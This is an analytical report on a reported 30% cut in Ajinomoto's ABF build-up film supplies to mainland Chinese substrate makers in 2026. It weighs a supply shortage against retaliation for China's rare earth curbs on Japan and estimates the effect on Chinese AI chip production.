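His other remarks, though, make it hard to see how costs alone would justify a 30% price increase. According to Digital Today, he said that rising material costs affect ABF less than other substrate materials because it contains no copper foil or glass fibre, and that raising its price merely because theirs had gone up could damage relations with customers. The increase may have applied only to some grades, or Ajinomoto may have reduced or dropped it.

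The May notice is still the better-supported part of the story, because some of its recipients confirmed it. Most likely, prices were unchanged in June and at least some customers faced an increase from July. Whether they paid the full 30% is unknown. Ajinomoto's results for April to June can't show this, because they cover the months before the increase. Quartr's summary of those results, *Ajinomoto (2802) Q1 2027 earnings summary*, mentions "agile pricing" as one response to higher costs, but the phrase refers to the whole group, which mostly sells food.

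### Why a higher price would not end a shortage

When a product is scarce, its price normally rises and some buyers drop out. But hardly any buyers would buy less ABF if its price rose 30%.

A 30% increase in the price of ABF would add little to the cost of an AI processor. Ajinomoto's electronic materials sales were ¥77 billion in the year to March 2025. If nearly all of that was ABF, and Ajinomoto supplied 95% of the 14.17 million m² in Zhongtai's estimate for 2024, the average price was about ¥5,700 per square metre. A large AI substrate that uses 0.14 m² of film, including some waste, would then contain about ¥800 worth, or a little over $5 at 150 yen to the dollar. The increase would add about $1.60 to the cost of a processor that Palliser says sells for $30,000 to $40,000. AI grades of the film cost more than the average, but even at five times the price, the increase would be about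 $8.

The price would have to rise many times over before AI chip companies bought less film. Makers of cheap processors would stop buying it long before that, and the remaining customers would have a strong reason to look for another material, as Nakamura fears. So at any price Ajinomoto is likely to charge, customers want more film than it can make, and the company has to decide who gets it.

Ajinomoto could ration the film in several ways. Cutting every order by the same percentage rewards customers who inflate their orders, though it looks fair. Basing deliveries on last year's purchases prevents that but penalises the fastest-growing customers. Ajinomoto could also serve customers with long-term contracts first, or prioritise certain products.

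There is some evidence for the last two. Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have booked substrate capacity through 2028 and are already pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030, according to Wang. A substrate maker that has sold its output that far ahead needs film for all of it and has a strong reason to secure the film early. A substrate maker without such customers has less to offer Ajinomoto in return for a firm commitment.

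Song reported on 26 August, citing industry sources, that Ajinomoto had recently decided to put AI and high-specification products first because ABF was short. This report is the closest thing to independent support for the shortage explanation. It came from South Korea less than two weeks after the first Chinese posts about the cut, and Song describes a decision about products, without mentioning China. A profit-seeking company would also make that choice. Quartr reports that the shift to more valuable grades helped raise the business's profit margin from 30% in the 2018 financial year to over 50% in 2025, so Ajinomoto can earn more from the same lines without changing prices.

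Putting AI first can turn a moderate shortage into a severe one for everybody else. Suppose customers order 100 rolls, 50 of them for AI products, and Ajinomoto can make only 85. If the AI customers get all 50, the others have to share 35 rolls instead of 50, a cut of 30%. In general, the cut for customers without priority is the overall shortfall divided by their share of orders, here 15% / 50%. By Zhongtai's figures, the AI share is about half in 2026, roughly midway between 30% in 2024 and 68% in 2028. An overall shortfall of 15% could therefore produce the 30% cut that James reported, if mainland customers mostly buy film for ordinary products. Those that make substrates for Chinese AI chips would presumably get priority.

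If the mainland took a tenth of the world's film, cutting its supply by 30% would free only 3% of the total. That could not cover a 15% shortfall, so Ajinomoto would also have had to cut deliveries to buyers of ordinary grades in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Neither Song nor Zhongtai mentions such cuts. Substrate makers in those countries would know whether they received a similar notice in August. If they kept their full supply, a shortage alone would not explain the cut to mainland customers.

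## The case that the cut answers China's export curbs on Japan

Politics is the obvious alternative explanation if substrate makers outside mainland China kept their full supply of film. China had been holding back rare earths and other materials from Japan since late 2025, and by August 2026 several Japanese suppliers to the chip industry were running short. In this explanation, Japan retaliated by withholding a material that Chinese substrate makers can hardly get elsewhere.

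Few people have openly argued that the cut answers China's export curbs. James gives only the order of events. Li calls the film a "pressure point" for China's plans for self-reliance, but that pressure need not come from Tokyo. The anonymous forum user who in August called the cut an export restriction came closest to making the argument.

Still, there is a serious argument that the cut was a reprisal. Japan had a motive, and ABF is one of the few goods for which China depends on Japan almost completely. A reprisal would also have cost Japan little. If the mainland buys a tenth of Ajinomoto's ABF, 30% of that is worth about ¥3 billion a year, or $20 million. By comparison, China and Japan traded about $304 billion of goods in 2025, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship*. Ajinomoto's lines are full, so it could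 even sell the withheld film to someone else and lose nothing. And if Ajinomoto privately told customers that it lacked capacity, Beijing would have no official measure to protest against. China's own shipments to Japan had dried up in a similar way weeks before Beijing announced anything.

### From licences for everyone to a ban for Japan

In April 2025, during its trade conflict with the United States, China began to require licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths to any country. Exporters have to declare what the material is for and who the customer is, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Officials can then grant the licence, refuse it or leave the application pending.

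A late export licence is not proof of political pressure, because delays in rare earth approvals began well before China's quarrel with Japan. In June 2025 the Japanese chamber of commerce in China complained of slow and inconsistent approvals, according to Caixin's *Japan's Business Leaders Call on China to Streamline Rare Earth Export Rules* (2025), and Suzuki had reportedly stopped making its Swift car at one factory for lack of material.

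The dispute started in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to deploy its armed forces if the attack threatened Japan's survival. Beijing, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, demanded a retraction, and Takaichi refused. By December, Chinese exports to Japan of dysprosium, terbium, yttrium oxide and gallium, a metal used in chips, had stopped, apart from a few tiny shipments of yttrium, according to Mining Weekly's *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (2026).

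China's formal ban came afterwards, on 6 January 2026. It prohibited exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users, for military purposes, and for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. The government did not list the items, as Chavez (2026) notes in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*. Japanese civilian buyers could still apply for licences under the 2025 system, but Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* describes stricter reviews for them than for buyers in other countries.

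The clause about strengthening Japan's military has no clear limits. Many Japanese industrial groups sell to both car makers and the defence ministry, so an official who wants to hold up a shipment can usually find a reason. RSIS's *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, predicted in February that this discretion would delay orders from purely civilian companies too. It contrasts the new system with 2010, when rare earth shipments to Japan fell sharply during a territorial dispute and Chinese officials denied any embargo.

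China also began naming companies. According to China Daily's *Japan pays price for misled security moves* (2026), it listed 40 Japanese entities in February, then in late June banned dual-use exports to 20 more and put another 20 under closer scrutiny. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* puts the total banned after June at 40, which implies that the February list was also half bans and half scrutiny. The Jakarta Post's *China imposes new export controls, deepening Japan row* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying the June additions "have participated in enhancing Japan's military capabilities".

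Licensing lets Beijing vary the pressure from month to month without changing the rules. The Standard reports that officials still issue occasional licences to avoid cutting Japanese companies off completely. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) describes the curbs as calculated to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

### How far shipments fell

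Published figures for the fall range from 44% to 98%. They differ because they cover different goods, use different base years and come from two customs services.

| Goods | Data | Period in 2026 | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and related products | Chinese exports | Up to June | 2025 | −43.8% |
| Seven controlled rare earths | Chinese exports | January–June | 2025 | −51% |
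| Dysprosium | Japanese imports | January–June | 2024 | −82%, to 13 t |
| Yttrium | Japanese imports | January–June | 2024 | −74%, to 204 t |
| Yttrium oxide | Japanese imports | January–September | 2025 | −70%, to 294 t |
| Yttrium oxide | Chinese exports | January–September | 2025 | −98%, to 18 t |

The 51% figure is from The Standard. The 43.8% figure, from TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026), is lower because it covers a wider range of goods, including some that China does not control. The Straits Times found no major disruption in light rare earths, which need no licence.

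TrendForce also gives the two Japanese figures for the first half of the year and compares them with 2024. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026) gives the same tonnages but calls the fall in dysprosium "year-on-year". It also says the comparison is with the period before China's restrictions. The restrictions began in April 2025, so 2024 must be the right base.

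The two yttrium oxide figures for January to September look contradictory. China recorded exports of 18 tonnes to Japan, against 887 a year earlier, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Japanese report. Japan recorded imports of 294 tonnes, 吳 (2026) writes in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*. But the Japanese figure covers every country of origin, while the Chinese one covers only direct shipments:

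- In 2025 Japan imported about 980 tonnes (294 is 30% of that), of which 887 came straight from China and about 93 from elsewhere.
- In 2026 it imported 294 tonnes, of which 18 came straight from China and 276 from elsewhere.

Japan's supplies from other countries roughly tripled, and some of that may be Chinese yttrium arriving indirectly. China's total yttrium oxide exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, while its exports to countries other than Japan rose from about 375 to 916 tonnes. Part of that increase was a recovery in sales to the United States from a very low level, but exports also grew to Germany and South Korea, which 吳 lists among Japan's alternative suppliers. Japan's share of China's yttrium oxide exports fell from 70% to 2%, which shows how closely China aimed the curbs at Japan.

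The dysprosium figures have a similar gap. China recorded no dysprosium exports to Japan in 2026, while Japan recorded 13 tonnes of imports, all in March and April. That material may have come from another country, or it may have been dysprosium-iron alloy, which customs services can classify separately from the pure metal and the oxide. Classification probably also explains why shipments of the seven controlled rare earths fell by only 51% when several had stopped altogether. Japan Today notes that the halted yttrium and scandium was material "not mixed or alloyed", so mixtures and alloys may have kept moving.

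China's exports of finished magnets to Japan stayed near normal until April, then fell to 123 tonnes in May and, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*, to 111 tonnes in July. In August, the month of the reported film cut, they recovered to 212 tonnes, only 17% below the year before, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). Business Recorder's *China's rare earths curbs extend pressure on supply to Japan* (2026) reports that gallium exports partly resumed in May after five months with almost none. The pressure on Japan therefore varied by material, and for magnets it was easing in August.

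### Tungsten, yttrium and the chip industry

China also controls exports of tungsten, which is not a rare earth. Exports of some intermediate forms to Japan fell to zero in January. Exports of tungsten carbide, the hard material in cutting tools, had been at zero for six months by July, and exports of unwrought tungsten in August were 95% lower than a year before. Recycling has reduced the impact. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70% of its tungsten from scrap, and Sumitomo Electric has two recycling plants.

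Scrap was less help to makers of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chip factories use to form tiny metal connections inside advanced chips. Tungsten powder accounts for more than 60% of the gas's production cost. Two large Japanese producers, Showa Denko Kanto and Central Glass, planned to suspend production in July and had warned customers including Samsung, according to Ma in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* The price of the gas had tripled in a year.

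Yttrium oxide coats the inside of chipmaking machines and protects it from the corrosive gases that etch silicon. 吳 reports that yttrium cost $1,087 per kilogram in Europe in September, about 174 times its price at the end of 2024. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes yttrium materials for these machines, had so little feedstock that it could export hardly any and was considering closing a sales office it had opened in China in April. The magnet maker Proterial had received no new Chinese export licences since November 2025. AGC, which also uses yttrium in coatings, was looking for other materials but had not had to stop production. TrendForce concluded in August that Japan's chip equipment industry had not yet suffered major disruption because companies were drawing on their stockpiles.

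All this gives Japan a grievance in the industry that ABF belongs to, though Ajinomoto has less of one because it is not among the companies harmed.

### The dispute since August

On 8 September China began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas for depositing thin films on chips. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* that the Chinese government accuses Japanese producers of selling it too cheaply. The deposits came out of an anti-dumping investigation, which normally takes months, so China must have begun the process before August, even though the date of the deposits, three weeks after the film story broke, suggests retaliation.

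In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's yttrium stocks would run out within months and that Tokyo had asked Washington to help get the curbs eased. The Japanese government denied that yttrium was about to run out. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

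Takaichi and China's president, Xi Jinping, shook hands at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November but held no talks, and Takaichi sat near the end of the table, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). Takaichi told reporters there that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972. This was not the retraction Beijing wanted, and the curbs were still in place going into December.

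China had thus been putting continuous pressure on Japan since late 2025, so any cut in film supply during 2026, whatever its cause, would have come "following Beijing's rare earth export curbs". The order of events that James reports is equally likely whether the cut was a reprisal or the result of a shortage, so it favours neither explanation. To choose between them, we need to know who decided on the cut and why, and the word "following" is compatible with at least three different claims about that.

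### An order from Tokyo

Japan could restrict ABF exports through its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The law requires exporters to get permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for goods on a control list, which mostly follows lists Japan has agreed with other industrial countries. The chip materials on the list include photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings for chip wafers, and certain heat-resistant plastics. ABF, an epoxy-based film that softens below 200 °C, does not appear to fit any of the entries. METI could add such film by ministerial ordinance, as it added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but it would have to publish the change.

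A second part of the rules, the catch-all control, covers almost any industrial product that might end up in weapons. METI can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, and it doesn't have to make that notice public. This is the most likely legal route to an unannounced restriction. But the control applies to specific buyers and uses, so while METI might use it to block all film for a substrate maker with military customers, it is poorly suited to a 30% cut for everyone on the mainland.

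Japan has used export rules on chip materials against a neighbour before. In July 2019, after South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime labourers, METI began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Tokyo cited security and denied that it was retaliating, though few South Koreans believed it. The episode shows that a Japanese government will restrict exports of chip materials during a political dispute. However, all three materials were already on the control list, and METI announced the measure three days before it took effect.

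No comparable measure for build-up film appears to be public. In late June The Straits Times described Tokyo's public response to the curbs as a joint pledge with other G7 countries to depend less on any single supplier of rare earths. On 7 July China Daily still wrote of "potential export controls" by Japan. Two months later, when China imposed the deposits on dichlorosilane, Japan's government promised only to "respond appropriately". If Chinese officials had known of a Japanese order on film, they would have had good reason to denounce it, because it would have supported their claim that Japan was the aggressor.

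Tokyo might instead have informally asked Ajinomoto to cut supplies. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through requests with no legal force, and such a request would leave no public record. But to bargain with the film, Tokyo would have to let Beijing know that film supplies would recover if rare earth supplies did. By June, diplomatic contact had almost stopped, and Chinese officials had repeatedly turned down the Japanese ambassador's requests for meetings. A secret cut could still have punished China or slowed its chip industry, but it could hardly have won concessions from Beijing.

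### Ajinomoto acting on its own

The second claim, that Ajinomoto itself chose to put pressure on China, is the least plausible. Ajinomoto would bear the risk, while magnet makers and tungsten processors would benefit if the pressure worked. China could add Ajinomoto to the list of banned companies or obstruct its other businesses there. Its staff could also be at risk. In May, Chinese authorities detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group, accusing them of trying to take products related to rare earths out of the country.

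Other Japanese executives were pushing for talks. Masayoshi Matsumoto, the head of Sumitomo Electric, which buys a lot of tungsten, said in Beijing in June that "we need to have talks with the Chinese government" if the situation continued. The Standard suggests that China may have designed the curbs to make Japanese businesses press their government for talks. It would be strange for Ajinomoto, a seasoning company, to retaliate on its own initiative, especially when its chief executive had just said he was reluctant to raise prices for fear of losing customers.

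### The easiest customers to cut

The third, more modest claim is that Ajinomoto didn't have enough film for all its customers, and the dispute influenced which ones got less. This could be true even if nobody ordered the cut or wanted to punish anyone.

Suppose two substrate makers, one in Taiwan and one on the mainland, want the same film at the same price. If Ajinomoto sees a 20% chance that the Chinese or Japanese government will soon block sales to the mainland, the mainland customer's future orders are worth a fifth less to it. The Taiwanese maker can probably also offer a longer commitment because of the American bookings that Wang reports. The Japanese government is also unlikely to complain if the mainland gets less.

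This version also fits the size of the cut better than a severe shortage does. A 30% cut to the mainland might free only about 3% of total supply, but that could cover a shortfall of up to 3% at Ajinomoto without affecting customers elsewhere. A shortfall that small could easily develop within two months of a chief executive saying that supply was adequate.

The cut has a good commercial argument against it, though. Chinese film makers are Ajinomoto's most determined new rivals, and they most need a substrate maker willing to test their products. Cutting supply to mainland customers gives those customers a reason to run the tests. If Ajinomoto expected to keep its mainland business, it would do better to spread a 3% shortfall across all its customers. The decision makes more sense if Ajinomoto had already concluded that mainland customers would switch to Chinese film as soon as they could.

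### Whether China's curbs could have reduced ABF output

The dispute could also have caused the cut unintentionally, if Ajinomoto needs a material that China is withholding. That seems unlikely. The main elements in ABF and its two protective plastic films are carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Of these, Japan Today lists only carbon, in the form of graphite, among the minerals under Chinese export control, and resin makers get their carbon from oil and gas.

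Ajinomoto keeps the recipe secret, so a minor ingredient could still fall under China's export curbs. Antimony is the obvious candidate, since China restricts it and manufacturers add its oxide to many plastics to make them burn less easily. But they normally pair it with bromine, and electronics companies have been moving to bromine-free insulators for years, so the film may not contain it. A shortage of magnets could delay the motors in new coating machines, but that would slow an expansion, not reduce output from existing lines. A missing ingredient would reduce supply to every country, unless Ajinomoto chose to put the whole loss on mainland China.

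The curbs could affect substrate makers more directly. Substrate makers drill the holes in a substrate's core with fine tungsten carbide bits, and Japanese companies are major producers of the bits. But a shortage of bits would mean fewer substrates and therefore less demand for film.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Four observations would help to separate these explanations. The table gives the result that each would lead one to expect.

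| | Shortage alone | Order from Tokyo | Pressure by Ajinomoto | Shortage, with the mainland easiest to cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers outside the mainland | Similar cuts for similar products | No cuts | No cuts | Small cuts or none |
| Foreign-owned plants on the mainland | Treatment depends on product and contract | Same cut as Chinese-owned plants | Little or no cut | Smaller cut if their contracts are long |
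| Grades | Mostly ordinary ones | Mostly AI ones | Mostly AI ones | Mostly ordinary ones |
| What ends the cut | More film | A political settlement | A political settlement | More film |

The foreign-owned plants in China would be especially useful evidence because an export control normally depends on where the goods go, not on who owns the factory. The Austrian company AT&S makes high-end substrates in Chongqing, and Taiwan's Nan Ya makes them in Kunshan. If both plants and their Chinese-owned neighbours lost 30% of their film, while the two companies' plants in other countries lost nothing, that would look like an order from the Japanese government. If the two plants kept their supply, Ajinomoto was choosing between customers, but we would still not know whether it chose by nationality or by contract.

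The grades of film cut are a weaker test of motive. A cut meant to hurt China would target low-loss film such as GL, which AI processors need, while a cut meant to put AI products first would fall on the ordinary grades. But mainland customers could also lose GL for purely commercial reasons if it was short and Ajinomoto served Nvidia's suppliers first.

Ajinomoto and its customers could answer the first three questions from their order books, but they do not appear to have done so publicly. Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, so a sudden drop at several substrate makers there would suggest that they were short of film too. Steady revenue would be weaker evidence that they had enough film, because higher prices can make up for lost volume.

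The fourth observation, whether supply moves with the dispute, is the only one with any public evidence so far. Magnet shipments to Japan nearly doubled between July and August, just as the film cut reportedly began, which would be unexpected if Japan were retaliating in step with China's curbs. But Chinese customs published the August figures only in September, so a decision made in early August would have been based on July's very low ones. Too little has changed since then to test the link further. The curbs on Japan continued through November, Ajinomoto's next factory is still years away, and the cut is still reported as 30%. The evidence will improve when one of these changes without the others, for example if Beijing resumes normal licensing while film is still scarce, or if Ajinomoto adds a second shift while the two governments are still not talking.

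## How far a 30% cut would limit Chinese chip production

A 30% cut in ABF would take away more than a quarter of mainland substrate makers' build-up film, and Chinese films could not fill the gap quickly. Chip production would probably fall by less, especially for AI chips, because they need only a modest share of the film and their other parts are harder to get.

Li is more alarmed, saying that materials such as ABF could be as hard to replace as lithography machines and advanced processors. Zhongtai goes further, warning that supply might stop altogether. Nobody prominent seems to have argued the opposite at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. A substrate maker that loses 30% of its film can choose which products to drop, and its customers may be able to buy finished substrates abroad. Leading Technology, a mainland substrate maker, said in 2026, when it was hoping to sell shares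 to investors, that its long relationships with suppliers gave it priority access to scarce materials.

### The size of the gap

Suppose mainland substrate makers use 100 units of film, of which 95 are imported and 5 are Chinese. If all the imports are ABF, a 30% cut removes 28.5 units. To replace them, Chinese film makers would have to raise their output from 5 units to 33.5, which is 6.7 times as much.

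The 95 and 5 figures are both poorly sourced, so the table shows how much the answer depends on them. In it, 100 units equals last year's demand.

| Assumption changed | Shortfall | Chinese output needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 33.5 | 6.7 times |
| Sekisui supplies 10 of the 95 imported units | 25.5 | 30.5 | 6.1 times |
| Self-sufficiency rate is 2% | 29.4 | 31.4 | 15.7 times |
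| Self-sufficiency rate is 10% | 27.0 | 37.0 | 3.7 times |
| Demand has grown 31%, and the cut is from last year's deliveries | 59.5 | 64.5 | 12.9 times |

The estimated shortfall of "more than a quarter" is fairly reliable because it hardly changes with the self-sufficiency rate. The "nearly seven times" figure for the required increase is less reliable because it is a ratio to a very small number, so it changes a great deal with that rate. The basic calculation leaves out growth in demand, which makes the biggest difference.

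The calculation also assumes that substrate makers have no film in stock, waste as much film as before and cut output of every product equally. These assumptions all exaggerate the damage. Chinese films had reached only small-batch supply by November, so in the short run substrate makers would have to rely almost entirely on other ways to offset the cut.

### Who uses the film

Two mainland substrate makers applied to list their shares in Hong Kong in 2026, which required them to disclose details of their business. Qunze Technology, the Suzhou subsidiary of Taiwan's Unimicron, applied on 8 June, according to GMT8 Press. Leading Technology, which makes FC-BGA substrates in Shenzhen, belongs to another Taiwanese group, Zhen Ding, which will keep control after the listing, according to I-Connect007's *Zhen Ding Board Approves Subsidiary Leading Technology's Hong Kong Listing Plan*. Qunze's accounts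 end in December 2025 and Leading's latest figures are from May 2026, so both sets of figures describe the market before the reported cut.

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which Qunze paid for a market study, valued the mainland FC-BGA market at 7.7 billion yuan in 2025 and put Qunze's share at 25.3%. It did not name the next two companies, but their descriptions fit AT&S of Austria, with 20.9%, and Leading, with 12.5%. So the three largest suppliers, which together hold 58.7% of the market, all belong to groups based outside the mainland.

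Chinese-owned substrate makers such as Shennan Circuits and Shenzhen Fastprint hold part of the rest. A company that fits Shennan's description leads the mainland market for package substrates of all types, with a 15.1% share, but is not among the top three in FC-BGA substrates.

If the top three plants kept their full supply because their parent companies buy film for the whole group, the cut would apply to only 41.3% of the imports. The shortfall would then be about 12 units instead of 28.5, assuming film use is proportional to sales.

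Unimicron could also pass some of its own film to Qunze. Their agreement lets Qunze buy up to 50 million yuan of equipment and raw materials a year from the rest of the group until 2028. Qunze does not publish its spending on ABF, but Leading spends about 11% of its FC-BGA revenue on it. At the same rate, Qunze would spend about 220 million yuan a year, and a 30% cut would deprive it of 66 million yuan of film. Its parent could replace three-quarters of that within the limit if it had film to spare and Qunze bought nothing else under the agreement.

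Leading's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much film the mainland uses. The company bought 109 million yuan of ABF in 2025 from a Japanese supplier whose description matches Ajinomoto Fine-Techno. It reports processing 727,000 panels that year but selling only 123,000, apparently because it counts a panel again each time the panel goes through the build-up stage. If each pass puts film on both faces of a 515 × 510 mm panel, a common size, Leading used about 380,000 m². At that volume, it paid about 285 yuan (5,900 yen) per square metre, close to the 5,700 yen implied by Ajinomoto's sales.

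If other mainland makers use the same amount of film per yuan of sales, the top three used about 1.8 million m² in 2025. The whole mainland could have used as much as 3 million m², but less if some of the 7.7 billion yuan market was imported substrates. The mainland would then account for between 10% and 16% of world film demand.

Most Chinese chips don't need this film. FC-BGA substrates, the type that uses it, make up only 28% of the mainland substrate market by value. Phone processors and memory chips mostly sit on substrates made with a different resin, and many simple chips sit on metal frames. The chips at risk are mainly PC and server processors, AI chips, network switch chips and chips for driver-assistance systems in cars.

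### Lost growth

The cut may hurt a fast-growing substrate maker mainly by preventing it from expanding. Leading processed 280,000 panels in the first quarter of 2026, or 93% of its installed capacity. It planned to finish equipping the plant by the fourth quarter, raising its capacity to 840,000 panels a quarter, and to open a second plant of the same size in early 2027.

If Ajinomoto held Leading's deliveries at 70% of their first-quarter level, Leading would have film for about 196,000 panels a quarter. Its first plant would run at less than 25% of full capacity, and its second would have no film. But if the 30% came off the larger orders Leading had planned to place, it could still process 588,000 panels a quarter, about twice as many as in the first quarter. That would slow the growth of Chinese substrate production but not reverse it.

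### Stocks, priorities and yields

Substrate makers can cover some of a shortage from stock. At the end of March, Leading held raw materials worth 334 million yuan, enough for about 125 days at the rate it was then using them, and said it had been stockpiling because supplies were tight. If it had 125 days of film, it could make up a 30% shortfall for 125 ÷ 0.3 days, or nearly 14 months, as long as its production didn't grow.

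Leading probably had less film than that. Its spending on ABF fell from 186 yuan per panel processed in 2024 to 149 in 2025 and 121 in early 2026. A company stockpiling film would normally buy more per panel. Cheaper grades or a second supplier could explain the fall, but the stockpile may have consisted largely of other materials, such as the gold salts on which Leading spent 121 million yuan in the first quarter. With 30 days of film, Leading could cover the shortfall for only 100 days.

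Substrate makers can also choose which products to make. If AI chips take about half of the mainland's film, as Zhongtai's figures suggest they do worldwide, substrate makers could supply them in full and cut film for everything else, including PC, network and car chips, by about 60%. AI chip production need not fall as long as it uses no more than about 70% of the film the mainland received before the cut.

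Leading may already be above that level. AI and high-performance computing brought in 301 million yuan in the first quarter, 81% of its FC-BGA sales. If film use is proportional to sales, dropping every other FC-BGA product would free only 19% of its film, and the AI and computing group would still lose about 14% of its supply. But that group includes ordinary server processors, and Leading could use their film for AI chips instead. Leading also makes 43% of its sales, across all types of substrate, to customers based outside the mainland, so it could favour Chinese buyers if its contracts allowed.

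Contracts could also keep Qunze from giving AI chips priority. Some chip companies have paid it deposits to reserve capacity, and at the end of 2025 it held about 3.5 billion yuan in these deposits, nearly twice its annual FC-BGA sales. If Qunze delivers less than it promised, it has to return more of the money. It would therefore tend to supply the customers who had reserved capacity, whether or not they made AI chips.

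Better yields would offset part of the cut, but not all of it on their own. If the share of good layers rose from 99% to 99.5%, the yield of boards with 18 build-up layers would rise from 83% to 91%, and each good board would need 9% less film. To offset the whole 30% cut, a plant would have to get 43% more good boards from the same film, which is possible only if its current yield is 70% or less.

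### Buying finished substrates abroad

A Chinese chip company can avoid the film shortage by buying its substrates from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, because the film in them would come out of another country's supply. Taiwanese companies alone had 41.3% of the world market for substrates made with build-up film in 2025, according to I-Connect007. Qunze has bought finished substrates from Unimicron and resold them to its customers, so at least one import route already exists.

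But FC-BGA substrates are scarce everywhere. In a study for Leading, Frost & Sullivan put world demand at 94.7% of supply in 2025 and forecast 104.7% in 2026 and 125.6% in 2030. On those figures, about 4.5% of demand would go unmet in 2026 and about a fifth in 2030. The forecast is rough, since the firm expected the mainland FC-BGA market to grow by 13.3% a year in its study for Leading and by 25.4% in its study for Qunze.

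If mainland plants make a tenth of the world's FC-BGA substrates, losing 28.5% of their film would remove about 3% of world supply. Unmet demand would rise from 4.5% to about 7%, unless plants elsewhere used the film that Ajinomoto withheld from the mainland. They would need idle production lines to do so, which they are unlikely to have during a substrate shortage. The cut could therefore leave lines idle in China without increasing output elsewhere.

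Chinese buyers would also compete with the American companies that have already reserved capacity. Unimicron is expanding with a NT$10 billion (about $310 million) land purchase in Hukou, northern Taiwan, DIGITIMES reported on 1 October. The expansion won't help soon, because a large substrate plant outside the mainland typically takes about five years to build and bring into volume production.

Imported substrates are most useful to a chip company that already has a qualified supplier abroad, because qualification for processors and AI chips usually takes two to four years. There may also be few suppliers to choose from for the most advanced AI server substrates, which TVBS News reports only Ibiden and Unimicron can make. Leading already mass-produces substrates 100 mm square with 24 or more layers, which suggests that TVBS's list is too short, at least for the substrates Chinese companies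 need.

Export controls also limit where some Chinese companies can buy. Since June 2025, Taiwanese companies have needed a government permit to export anything to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, or to SMIC, its largest chip foundry. Qunze and Leading both say they have sold to customers on the US Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Mainland plants with Taiwanese owners may therefore be hard to replace for the companies that have the most trouble buying abroad.

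### Whether film runs out first

An AI chip needs a processor die from a foundry, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a substrate made with ABF film. Whichever is scarcest limits the number of finished chips. If a company has enough dies for 100 chips, enough memory for 80 and enough film for 130, it can make 80 chips. A 30% cut in film would leave enough for 91, so the company could still make 80.

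China's position probably resembles this example, because its AI chips need little film compared with what the mainland buys. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A large 18-layer substrate takes 0.138 m² of film, including boards lost to defects. At that rate, 200,000 chips would need about 28,000 m², or 7% of what Leading alone appears to have used in 2025.

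Kessler's figure is old, and other estimates were several times higher. But even two million chips would need only about 280,000 m² of film. By the lower estimate of how much film it uses, the mainland would still have at least 1.3 million m² a year after losing 28.5% of its supply. On the 110 mm substrates with twelve layers a side that Ibiden expects in 2028, two million chips would need about 700,000 m², little more than half of the remaining film.

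Dies and memory are harder for Chinese companies to get than film, and a shortage of either is likely to limit production first. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Chinese foundries have to make their most advanced chips with older equipment, in more steps and with more defects. In December 2024 Washington also barred sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, leaving Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles and on domestic producers that were still learning to make it. It is difficult to say whether dies or memory will limit production more, because that depends on the size of the stockpiles and on how many good dies the foundries get from each wafer.

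Build-up film comes in grades that are not interchangeable, which this reasoning ignores. If low-loss grades such as GL were a small part of mainland purchases and Ajinomoto took most of the 30% from them, Chinese AI chips could run short while there was plenty of film for PC processors. A chip company couldn't simply switch to an ordinary grade, because the new film would need to be qualified and would lose more of the signal. A cut concentrated in low-loss grades is therefore much more likely to seriously damage AI chip production than one spread evenly across all grades.

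### What has happened since August

As of early December, no Chinese chip company or substrate maker appears to have publicly blamed the film cut for lost production. Before the cut, Leading had reported no significant shortage of any raw material, but it warned investors that ABF had recently been in short supply across the industry.

The closest thing to evidence since then is the revenue of Leading's parent, Zhen Ding, which reached a monthly record of NT$26.4 billion in September, up 36% from a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES, which credits demand for mobile devices and AI. That figure is almost useless for judging film supply, because Leading's FC-BGA sales, at their early 2026 level, would be only about 2% of the group's. Losing 30% of them would lower Zhen Ding's revenue by well under 1%.

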